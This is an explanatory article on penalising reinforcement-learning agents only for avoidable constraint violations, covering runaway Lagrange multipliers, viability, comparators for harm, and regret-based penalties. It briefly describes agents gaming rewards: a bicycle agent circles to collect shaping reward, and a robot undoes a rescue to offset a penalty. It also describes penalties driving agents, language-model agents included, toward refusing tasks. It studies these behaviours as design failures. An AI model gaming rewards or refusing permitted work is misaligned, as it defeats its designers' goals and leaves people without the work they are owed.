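# Penalising reinforcement-learning agents only for violations they could have avoided

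## Unavoidable violations and the trouble with a fixed penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, chooses an action, and then receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, and designers usually discount it so that later rewards count for less. The action value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. Learning algorithms use experience to shift the policy towards actions with higher values.

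Many tasks come with a constraint, such as not hitting anything. A violation cost is a number, zero or more, that measures how badly a step or an episode (one complete run of the task) breaks the constraint. The simplest way to train an agent to respect the constraint is to multiply the violation cost by a penalty weight, λ, and subtract the result from the reward. This is an unconditional penalty, meaning that the agent loses the same amount whether or not it could have avoided the violation.

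Researchers have also proposed penalties that depend on whether the agent had a better alternative. The idea goes by several names (counterfactual harm, excess violation, feasibility), none of them standard. Whether such a penalty is worth the added complexity depends on what an unconditional penalty gets wrong, which in some respects is less than it seems.

In an invented example, a vehicle can drive fast for a reward of 3, drive slowly for a reward of 1, or stay parked for a reward of 0. An obstacle appears on half of trips. A fast vehicle always hits it, which gives a violation cost of 1, while a slow vehicle can avoid it by braking. Separately, the vehicle may be on an icy ramp, where braking gives a violation cost of 0.4 and no reward, and not braking gives a violation cost of 1 and a reward of 1. The penalty weight is 10 and there is no discounting.

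| Situation | Action | Reward | Expected violation cost | Reward minus 10 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Drive fast | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Trip | Drive slowly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trip | Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Icy ramp | Brake | 0 | 0.4 | −4 |
| Icy ramp | Do not brake | 1 | 1 | −9 |

With this weight, the unconditional penalty gives the sensible action the higher score in both cases. Slow driving beats fast driving at any weight above 4, where 3 − 0.5λ falls below 1, and braking wins on the ramp at any weight above about 1.7. Oddly, though, a vehicle that takes the best possible action on the ramp still scores −4, far below a parked one.

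### From a fixed weight to a multiplier

All of this depends on choosing a good penalty weight. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a bad one usually leads to either an over-cautious policy or violations that never stop. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard the choice is in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With two of the constraints, 2 of 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and did the task well, and with all three, none of 343 runs did.

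The standard way round this is to fix a limit on violations and let the algorithm find the weight. Write J for the policy's expected return, C for its expected violation cost and d for the limit. The constrained problem is to make J as large as possible while C stays at or below d. Lagrange's method folds the two into one quantity:

J − λ (C − d)

Training then alternates. The policy improves this quantity at the current λ, and after each round the algorithm updates λ with a step size η:

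new λ = max(0, λ + η (C − d))

The penalty weight is now a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the usual method, which adjusts the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, and keeps raising the multiplier until the constraint holds.

Even on well-behaved problems, the rule reacts late and overshoots. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this happens because it adds up past errors, like the integral term of a feedback controller. A more important problem here is that "until the constraint holds" assumes some policy can meet the limit. Belouadah and colleagues state this as a formal assumption (a policy exists that meets the constraint with a margin), but many environments do not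 satisfy it.

### States with no way out

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle stands 30 metres ahead and there is no room to steer round it, every available policy ends in a collision. However, a cost function that penalises contact would not register a violation until the vehicle hits the obstacle.

A state is viable if at least one policy can keep the constraint satisfied from there onward. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of all viable states by its established name, the viability kernel. Other authors call these states feasible. A violation is unavoidable from a given state if no available course of action could have prevented it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) gives limited actuation, meaning limits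 on what brakes and motors can do, as one reason a state can satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a violation.

This definition always refers to a starting state, which matters for penalties. One second before the vehicle was 30 metres from the obstacle, it was 50 metres away and could still have stopped. The collision became unavoidable because the vehicle didn't brake during that second. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a simulated emergency-braking task. A controller that plans only five steps ahead continues towards its goal for too long, and by the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can but a violation is already certain. Similarly, on the fast trip in the table, contact is inevitable once the obstacle appears but was avoidable when the trip began.

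Unavoidable violations also vary in severity. Full braking cuts the vehicle's impact speed from 20 to 10 metres per second, which removes three quarters of the crash energy. Methods that sort states by feasibility therefore still try to limit harm in the infeasible ones. *FAITH* (2026) defines a policy's peak harm as the worst value a harm function reaches along its path, and switches to minimising that peak outside the feasible set. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) makes the same switch. On the icy ramp, likewise, the vehicle can avoid 0.6 of the cost but not the other 0.4.

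The definition of a viable state needs more care when outcomes are random. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) counts a state as viable if, for every outcome of the random events, some sequence of actions would have satisfied the constraint. The sequence may differ between outcomes, so an agent that must act before it knows the outcome may be unable to choose the right one. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) instead requires a single policy that avoids failure with probability one. This test is stricter, and it seems fairer for deciding what the agent could have avoided.

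### How the multiplier runs away

Suppose that an environment sometimes puts the agent into states that are not viable, so no policy can get its average violation cost below 0.2. The designer, who may not know this, sets a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 1. Each update then adds at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 to the multiplier, and more if the policy is worse than the best possible. After 1,000 updates, the multiplier has grown by at least 150.

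At a multiplier of 150, a reduction of 0.01 in violation cost outweighs 1.5 units of reward, which is more than the reward for the slow trip in the example. The multiplier keeps rising even though the agent may have found the safest possible policy hundreds of updates earlier.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that, for a fixed policy, the objective for the multiplier λ is linear. When cost exceeds the limit, the exact solution is therefore the largest λ the designer allows. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that the multiplier is infinite when the problem is infeasible. Vaskov and colleagues conclude that penalising unavoidable violations drives multipliers up indefinitely and destabilises learning.

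Roy and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under a constraint it could not meet, never touching the ground, and then replacing it with an achievable constraint for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier grew without bound. The error of the critic, the part of the system that estimates action values, diverged, and performance collapsed. This is an extreme case, since the constraint failed everywhere rather than in a few states, and the experiment was used to demonstrate a remedy. But the update rule responds only to the average cost, so occasional disasters that keep the average above the limit should have the same effect more slowly. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that even when the limit is achievable, the multiplier can grow very large while the agent is still learning to meet it, and that methods with a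 separate policy and critic handle large swings in value poorly.

One repair, from Roy and colleagues, is to rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task add up to one. In their test this kept both the multiplier and the critic's error bounded. But the impossible constraint's share can still rise, which shrinks the share left for the task, and they acknowledge that the agent can then make little or no progress on the task. Another repair is to set a hard maximum on λ, but the multiplier climbs to the maximum and stays there, so the designer is back to a fixed weight. Raising the limit above 0.2 works if someone knows the figure of 0.2, but it stops working when the mix of situations changes.

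Because a single multiplier λ applies in every state, violations in unviable states also raise the penalty in viable ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the typical result of a uniform penalty as a policy that is too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is a lot. Their approach, like that of *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* proves that the multiplier of an infeasible state still goes to infinity under the standard update, and uses this to classify states: a multiplier near zero marks a state comfortably inside the feasible region, a finite one marks the boundary, and one that keeps growing marks an infeasible state. However, Zhang and colleagues report that an overshoot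 at one state spreads to its neighbours, because the network generalises between similar inputs.

### What does not go wrong

A penalty for an unavoidable violation often has no effect on the agent's choice of action. If every action in a state leads to the same violation cost, now and later, the penalty lowers every action value there by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. A softmax policy, which picks actions at random but favours those with high values, is also unchanged, because a constant added to every value cancels out. The constant also cancels in methods that learn from the advantage, which is the action value minus the average value of the state. For example, if another car will hit the agent whatever it does, the penalty does not, in exact arithmetic, make the agent any worse at choosing what to do before the collision.

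Massiani and colleagues prove a stronger result for a fixed penalty on failure. They assume that the system is deterministic and starts in viable states, and that the time between leaving the viability kernel and failing has an upper bound. Under those conditions, the best policy for the penalised problem is also the best policy for the constrained one whenever the penalty exceeds some finite threshold. The values of states inside the kernel then do not depend on how low the values outside it are, so even a very large penalty for unavoidable failure is harmless in principle for this class of problems.

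The result depends heavily on its conditions. The required penalty contains a factor of one over the discount factor raised to the number of steps before failure. With 100 steps, that factor is about 2.7 for a discount factor of 0.99 and about 38,000 for a discount factor of 0.9. A short-sighted agent may therefore need a very large penalty, which the same paper concedes hurts exploration and makes the numerical problem harder to solve. The result also fails when the designer tolerates some risk. In the paper's counterexample, the correct policy takes a risky action one time in ten. Always taking the risk is best if the penalty is below 10, never taking it is best if the penalty is above 10, and every policy scores the same at exactly 10, so no fixed penalty singles out the correct policy.

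The theorem also assumes that the agent starts in a viable state. If an agent can land on the icy ramp through no fault of its own, the penalty leaves the ranking of actions there unchanged only if it is the same for every action, and even then it changes the value of being on the ramp. That value affects every earlier decision that might lead to the ramp. Sometimes the designer wants this effect. In the case of the vehicle that was going too fast a second earlier, the penalty for a crash that had become unavoidable teaches the agent to slow down in time. The agent would not learn this under a scheme that waived the penalty whenever the violation was unavoidable at the final moment.

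### Noise, refusal and narrow training

The cancellation above happens in expectation, but real agents learn from samples, so the penalty still adds noise. For example, a pothole might appear at random on half of all trips and incur a cost of 1 whichever of two routes the vehicle takes, while the routes differ in reward by 2. With a penalty weight of 10, the penalty is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the rest, a standard deviation of 5. The agent then needs about 50 trips on each route to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference between them to 1. With a weight of 150, it needs 11,250 trips on each. An agent that sees the pothole before choosing a route can learn separate values for trips with and without one, which removes most of this noise, but agents seldom observe everything that affects their costs.

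Refusal is the effect on earlier choices carried to its end. Suppose a delivery pays 3 and its only route crosses the icy ramp. The best the vehicle can do is 3 − 4 = −1, so it stays parked. If 10 per unit of violation is what the harm is really worth, staying parked is correct and there is nothing to fix. The refusal is a mistake when the weight overstates the harm, and a runaway multiplier guarantees that sooner or later it will: at a weight of 150 the same delivery scores −57. Roy and colleagues saw agents settle into something like this. With five constraints imposed at once, their agent learned to satisfy all of them and failed the navigation task entirely. Those constraints were achievable together, so the case demonstrates the pull towards doing nothing and not the effect of unavoidable costs as such. An additional requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes got the agent moving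 again. (Penalties can push a language-model agent towards refusal in much the same way.)

Designers who know about this problem tend to avoid it by starting every training episode in a state they are confident is viable. Vaskov and colleagues call this common practice but warn that an agent trained this way may rarely or never visit the edge of the viability kernel, and may behave badly if it ends up there after deployment. In their simulated rover task, the safe starts put the vehicle at a standstill in the middle of a corridor. When they allowed any position and a non-zero starting speed, half of the starts fell outside the region where their fallback manoeuvre, hard braking while steering to the centre, could prevent a violation. The safe starts therefore leave out a lot of experience. They also can't keep the constraint achievable if other actors or outside forces can push the agent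 out of the kernel.

It is harder to say how much the narrow starts hurt. In a second task, parking a tractor-trailer, the best of the methods that trained from a standstill prevented violations in 94% of the cases where hard braking would have prevented them. This matched the best method overall, but its violations were more severe. That method also counted violations without regard to their size, so the greater severity cannot be attributed to the starting states alone. Vaskov and colleagues instead favour letting episodes start anywhere and constraining only the harm that an agent causes beyond what a default policy would have caused in the same circumstances.

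## Choosing the alternative the agent is judged against

The default policy in that proposal is one kind of comparator, the action or policy whose result the designer compares with the agent's. The agent's regret is its expected violation cost minus the comparator's. (In online-learning theory, "regret" means a shortfall in reward, which is a different quantity.) The choice of comparator can change what the agent learns to do, as in the icy ramp example.

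Suppose the designer sets the vehicle's penalty to 10 times its regret when the regret is positive, and to zero otherwise. As before, the violation cost on the ramp is 0.4 if the vehicle brakes and 1 if it doesn't.

| Comparator on the ramp | Comparator's cost | Charge for braking | Charge for not braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unconditional penalty) | – | 4 | 10 |
| Least-violating action | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
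| Default policy of braking | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed acceptable cost of 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |

The vehicle brakes under every comparator except doing nothing. When it is judged against doing nothing, sliding down the ramp incurs no penalty and earns a reward of 1, so the vehicle slides.

### The best available action

Under the most literal reading of "could have avoided", the designer compares the agent with the least-violating course of action open to it. The agent is then penalised for everything beyond the unavoidable amount of violation, including small lapses. The designer has to know the lowest amount of violation that any available action could lead to, which requires a search or a learned estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent is penalised for violations it could not have avoided.

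When outcomes are random, "best" can mean best on average or best in hindsight, and these differ a lot. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% of patients survive under either treatment.

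If the comparator is the treatment with the best average survival, a doctor has zero regret with either treatment. If it is whatever would have saved the particular patient, she is held responsible for the deaths of 16% of patients whichever treatment she picks. Responses to the two treatments are independent in the model that Richens and colleagues use, so 80% of the patients who die under one would have lived under the other. If the comparator is no treatment, she is held responsible for the deaths of 0% of patients with the first treatment and 10% with the second, which fits the preference for the first treatment that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors.

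The hindsight version penalises an agent for not knowing the future. The same problem arose with definitions of viability that allow a different sequence of actions for each random outcome. Limiting the comparator to the agent's information avoids this problem.

### A default policy

A fixed fallback such as braking is much easier to use, because the designer only has to work out what one policy would have done. The agent is not penalised as long as it does no worse than the fallback. This is too lenient when a better option was available. If swerving would have avoided a collision and braking would not, a vehicle that brakes and crashes has zero regret.

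Using whatever the agent would otherwise have done as the default can excuse harmful behaviour. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a villain who sprays tear gas in one of his victim's eyes and who would otherwise have sprayed both. Compared with that default, he has made the victim better off. Similarly, a learning agent judged against an earlier version of its own policy could avoid a penalty for mild recklessness if the earlier policy was more reckless.

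Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about the harm choose the default, and in their examples the choice often follows from the agent's duties. If a bystander with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, the natural default is no treatment, so the bystander has failed to help but has done no harm. A doctor who leaves the patient untreated against clinical guidelines has done harm, because the natural default is then the treatment the guidelines require. A designer who makes doing nothing the default for every agent therefore assumes that none of them has a duty to act.

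### Doing nothing, and undoing

Researchers who study side effects, aiming to stop agents from disrupting things unrelated to their task, have argued at length about using doing nothing as a baseline. One version compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the episode began. The agent can then lower its penalty by undoing what it has done, which they call offsetting.

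Some offsetting is welcome. If a delivery robot opens a yard gate to get in, and a dog will escape if the gate stays open, the robot should close the gate behind it. Penalising any difference from a world where the robot did nothing gives it a reason to do so. But the robot might also earn a one-off reward for pulling a bicycle out of the way of a reversing lorry. The same penalty then gives it a reason to collect the reward and push the bicycle back into the lorry's path, because the lorry would have crushed the bicycle if the robot had done nothing.

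The designer can instead restart the comparison at every step, comparing each action with doing nothing from then on. The rescued bicycle would stay safe if the robot did nothing, so the robot is penalised for pushing it back. However, an open gate would stay open, so the robot has no reason to close it. The designer could look further ahead and penalise the robot for the dog's escape when the robot opens the gate, but then the robot would be penalised even if it was about to close the gate. To take that plan into account, the designer has to simulate the agent's own policy after the action. This requires a model of the whole environment, whereas the simpler comparison only requires predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

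Another response is to keep the original baseline, accept that offsetting is sometimes good, and change the task reward so that the robot earns it for as long as the bicycle stays safe, instead of once for moving it.

A penalty on positive regret avoids part of this problem. Rescuing the bicycle makes the violation cost lower than in the do-nothing world, so the robot has nothing to gain by pushing it back. But the robot wouldn't be penalised for pushing it back either, because the bicycle is crushed in the do-nothing world too, so the repaired task reward is still useful.

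### Default action or acceptable outcome

The designer can use a fixed acceptable outcome as the comparator, such as nobody getting hurt, rather than an action, and penalise the agent for anything worse. Setting this standard doesn't require a model of the environment, but if the standard allows no violations, the penalty is the same as the unconditional one.

Beckers and colleagues therefore add a condition. In their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing, called the default utility, and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one. They point out that the default may be impossible to reach. If surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, a successful operation still leaves the patient short of good health, but it would be strange to say that the surgeon did harm.

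Simply comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise misses the cause of a harm when someone else was about to do the same thing. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses the clubs whatever Alice does, so the comparison doesn't count her theft as the cause. An agent trained on it would learn that it can steal without penalty whenever another thief is about to steal the same thing.

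Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a theory of actual causation, which allows some facts to be held fixed while the action changes. If we remove Alice's robbery but hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob, Bob still has his clubs. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by leaving out the effect of Alice's action on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to leave out gives the modeller too much freedom.

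Their other objection concerns a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline and does not imply moral approval, so anyone who wants to know whether the medicine hurt the patient should compare with no treatment. The reply works, but it means the definition cannot be applied until somebody has picked a baseline. The default utility must also be chosen, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for doing so and regard the flexibility as an advantage. For training purposes, zero may be the right penalty anyway, since the doctor could not have foreseen the reaction.

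The two definitions give different results in a case that Richens and colleagues devised. A soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

Compared with attempting a rescue, the officer did no harm by staying, because the soldier would have died either way. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, however, staying did cause harm. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, and suppose the officer had gone into the water, the soldier lives, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death. Their narrower category of strict harm doesn't clear him either, since it exempts an action only if the alternative would have turned out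 worse.

Richens and colleagues reach the better verdict here if the aim is to penalise only avoidable violations, because nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. Penalising the officer for staying would also push him towards a rescue that is certain to fail, since in the model a failed attempt does not count as a cause of the death.

An agent judged against a fixed outcome could also leave damage for others to repair. If Alice steals Bob's money and Eve replaces it out of pity, Bob is back at his default, so by this definition Alice has done no harm.

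### Blame for causing and for hastening

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) trains an agent that is penalised for a bad outcome only to the extent that it is to blame for one of the causes. The test case is a camper in a dry forest. The camper gets a reward of 10 for camping at a safe spot and 20 for camping at a convenient but unsafe spot, which starts a forest fire. A fire carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will eventually burn the forest down whatever the camper does.

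The total is therefore −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping. The fire lowers both totals by the same amount, so the extra 10 makes unsafe camping the better choice. Comparing with the least-violating action would not help, since the forest burns under every policy and the camper's regret is zero.

In Herlau's method, a program works out the actual causes of the fire from a causal diagram that the designer supplies. For each cause, it then estimates how much the agent brought that cause forward. If T is the expected number of steps until the cause occurs after the agent's action, and T_max is the longest delay that any action could have achieved, then:

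blame = 1 − T / T_max

For example, if an action brings something about in 2 steps when the agent could have held it off for 20, the action has a blame of 0.9. The penalty for the fire is multiplied by the largest blame among its causes.

The method also records the longest delay that was possible earlier in the episode and reduces it by one at each step. So an agent that makes a disastrous choice and then does the best it can is still to blame, as with the vehicle that could have braked a second earlier. If the agent gets back to a safe state, the record resets and the agent is no longer to blame.

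Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind. The ordinary agents averaged −80, which means they burned down the forest, and the agents with the causal penalty averaged about −90, which means they camped safely. The blame factor was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire, giving penalties of about 98.9 and 0.2. When the agent's actions did not always take effect, the factor for the campfire fell to 0.741.

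This is a small demonstration, and Herlau accepts that a designer could get the same behaviour by adjusting the reward directly. The method also requires a causal diagram and a way to read its variables off the agent's states, which would be hard to supply for a busy road. The method penalises the camper, which seems right, but strictly speaking the violation was unavoidable, because the forest would have burned anyway. A designer who wants agents not to cause damage themselves, even damage that would happen without them, needs more than a test of avoidability.

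### Duties that conflict

When a violation is unavoidable because the rules conflict, an agent can compare its options by how badly each one breaks a ranked set of rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to check whether the rules, with their exceptions and priorities, forbid an action in the current state. If every action is forbidden, a supervising program can pick the "lesser evil", the action that breaks the rules least. This method requires no model of the environment, but somebody has to write the rules, rank them, and label the relevant facts in each state.

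Neufeld trained agents with a fixed penalty for forbidden actions. In a small version of Pac-Man with a rule against eating ghosts, the penalty cut the average number of ghosts eaten per game from 0.851 to 0.142. When the supervisor also filtered the agent's moves during play, the average fell to 0.001. The only ghost eaten in those games was an accident: Pac-Man ran into it just as he ate the pellet that made ghosts edible.

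If a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower one, the agent receives no penalty for breaking the lower one. Neufeld's example is a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. This seems right when the emergency is outside the driver's control. Neufeld acknowledges that it may be wrong when the agent's own actions created the conflict, and leaves the distinction to future work. Another weakness is that the training penalty is all or nothing, so an agent that ought to do A and, failing that, B receives the same penalty for B as for something worse.

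Logicians call a duty that arises from breaking another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* gives each duty its own penalty. The agent is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market through country with bandits. Entering a dangerous area brings a penalty of 5. If bandits attack, the merchant ought to hand over the goods, and the penalty for not doing so is 120.

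The experimenters forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. Later, when it had a choice, it went around a second dangerous area even though the route through that area offered more resources. This required the penalty to apply separately to each entry. Neufeld and colleagues note that if the first violation had triggered the penalty permanently, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

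The merchant incurred a penalty of 5 for an entry it could not avoid, but this did no harm because every available route included the same penalty. The small penalty also discourages the agent from getting into trouble, while the large one governs its conduct once it is there, a combination that a single comparator handles badly. On the icy ramp, a designer could similarly set a small penalty for arriving there and a large one for not braking. The designer still has to choose the sizes of the penalties, and Neufeld and colleagues found theirs by trial and error.

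An agent can also learn a ranking. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge. It has a duty not to push people into the water and a duty to rescue anyone who is drowning. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, corrects the robot's mistakes. The robot learns from these corrections which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both. The lower-ranked duty still applies whenever the robot can fulfil both.

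If rescue ranks first, the robot may push one person off the bridge to reach another in the water. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable. But a simple ranking doesn't account for how likely the rescue is to succeed or how many people are on the bridge, whereas violation costs can reflect both.

### Whether refusing the job counts

All these comparisons depend on which options the designer includes. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, who would have suffered much worse in the collision. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car has only two options, the fence or the collision. Given those options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that with a warning he could have steered round the vehicle. If warning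 him is included as an option and he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

For an agent that does jobs, the most important option is often turning the job down, as with the delivery worth 3 across the icy ramp.

If staying parked counts as an alternative, the comparator's cost is 0. The best trip, with braking on the ramp, then has a regret of 0.4 and a penalty of 4. The penalty exceeds the reward for the delivery, so the vehicle stays parked.

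If the vehicle's trip is compared only with other ways of making the delivery, the best trip is compared with itself. Its penalty is 0 and its score is 3, so the vehicle makes the trip. The vehicle still has a reason to brake, because not braking would earn 1 more but add a penalty of 6.

If refusal counts as an alternative, the conditional penalty in this example becomes the same as an unconditional one. A parked vehicle violates nothing, so every trip is penalised in full for its violations. The same happens whenever an agent can refuse without committing a violation and the comparison starts before it has accepted the job. An agent that puts compliance ahead of its task, as Neufeld's agents do, would refuse this delivery however large the reward.

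Leaving refusal out of the comparison has the opposite fault. The vehicle is not penalised for the unavoidable 0.4, so it would cross the ramp for a reward of 0.01, even if worse ice raised the unavoidable amount to 0.9. A designer can leave refusal out without noticing, by starting the comparison when the vehicle is already on the ramp and can no longer refuse.

An intermediate option is to allow each delivery a fixed amount of violation cost, a, and penalise only the excess. The penalty for the best trip is then 10 × (0.4 − a), and the vehicle accepts the job if a is above 0.1. The right allowance depends on what the vehicle is carrying and who is exposed to the risk. It might be generous for blood needed at a hospital and zero for a parcel that can wait until the ice melts. Someone has to decide how much risk the delivery justifies before anyone can say which violations the vehicle could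 have avoided.

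## Turning the comparison into a penalty

After choosing a comparator, the designer still has to turn the agent's regret into a deduction from its reward. The calculation is simplest when the comparator is the least-violating course of action open to the agent. Write V(s) for the lowest expected violation cost that any policy can achieve from state s onward. Write Q(s, a) for the lowest expected violation cost once the agent takes action a in state s, including any cost of the action itself. The regret of that decision is:

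regret(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The safest action has zero regret, and no action has negative regret. On the icy ramp V is 0.4, so braking has a regret of 0 and not braking has a regret of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. On an ordinary trip V is 0, so driving fast has a regret of 0.5.

Q assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the action, even if it won't. This ties each violation to the decision that caused it. Suppose a vehicle sets off slowly and then fails to brake for an obstacle. Setting off slowly has zero regret, because a safe trip was still possible. Failing to brake has a regret of 1. If Q used the agent's real future behaviour, the same collision would count against both decisions.

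### Three forms of penalty

The simplest penalty is a proportional charge, λ × regret. Alternatively, the designer can put the full violation cost behind a gate, a rule that lets the penalty through only if regret exceeds a threshold:

penalty = λ × Q(s, a) if regret(s, a) > threshold, and 0 otherwise

A smooth gate replaces the sudden switch with a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1:

penalty = λ × Q(s, a) / (1 + exp(−(regret(s, a) − threshold) / width))

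The table applies each form to the ramp, with a penalty weight of 10, a threshold of 0.1 and a width of 0.05. The scores include the reward of 1 for not braking.

| Penalty | Score for braking | Score for not braking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | −4 | −9 | 5 |
| Proportional charge | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Gate | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| Smooth gate | −0.48 | −9.00 | 8.52 |

Braking is the better action in all three cases, by 5 under both the unconditional penalty and the proportional charge, and by 9 under the gate. The gate's margin is larger because the gate penalises a vehicle that doesn't brake for the unavoidable 0.4 as well as the avoidable 0.6, and doesn't penalise a vehicle that brakes.

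That difference can change the vehicle's decision. Suppose it could also steer onto the verge, which saves its cargo for a reward of 3 and has a violation cost of 0.6. The vehicle chooses the verge under the unconditional penalty, where the verge scores −3 and braking scores −4, and under the proportional charge, where they score 1 and 0. Under the gate the verge scores −3 and braking scores 0, so the vehicle brakes and loses the cargo.

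The gate also makes the penalty jump. On the ramp, an action with a regret of 0.09 receives no penalty, while one with a regret of 0.11 receives a penalty of 5.1. A smooth gate removes the jump, but it gives the vehicle that brakes a penalty of 0.48, even though braking was the best it could do.

### Why a proportional charge keeps the same best policy

The matching gaps in the table follow from a general result. The lowest cost after an action is the cost of the step itself, c, plus the lowest cost still to come from whatever state follows:

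Q(s, a) = c + expected V(next state)

Subtracting V(s) from both sides gives:

regret(s, a) = c + expected V(next state) − V(s)

A step's regret is therefore its violation cost plus the expected change in the unavoidable cost still ahead. For the vehicle that was 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second and did not brake in time, counting any contact as a violation cost of 1, the sums are:

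| Step | Violation cost | V before | V after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to brake at 50 metres | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brakes at 30 metres, too late | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hits the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | | 1 |

Over a whole episode, every V except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last V is zero, because no more violations can happen after the episode ends. This leaves:

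expected total regret = expected total violation cost − V(starting state)

The agent's policy does not affect V(starting state), so at the same penalty weight the proportional charge and the unconditional penalty differ by the same amount, λ × V(starting state), for every policy. All policies therefore rank in the same order under both penalties, so the optimal policies are the same. A vehicle that starts 30 metres from the obstacle receives a penalty of 10 for an unavoidable crash under the unconditional penalty and none under the proportional charge, but the best way to drive is the same.

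The equation is a case of the performance-difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies as a sum of differences at individual decisions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a discounted version by the same cancellation. The equivalence also holds for discounted costs if the designer calculates V with the agent's discount factor.

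Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn, also leads to the same result. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give each state a number, called its potential. At each step, they add the discounted potential of the new state to the reward and subtract the potential of the old one. They prove that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of potential. The proportional charge is, on average, an unconditional penalty plus shaping of this kind, with a potential of −λV.

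Shaping with a potential is harmless because the agent loses any extra reward it has gained once it returns to where it started, so it cannot profit from going in circles. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and received extra reward for progress, without a potential. It rode in circles to collect the reward and never reached the goal.

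Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward other than a difference in potential can change the optimal policy in some environment, unless it only rescales the original rewards. Gates are not differences in potential, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In the case of the cargo on the verge, a gate changes the best action.

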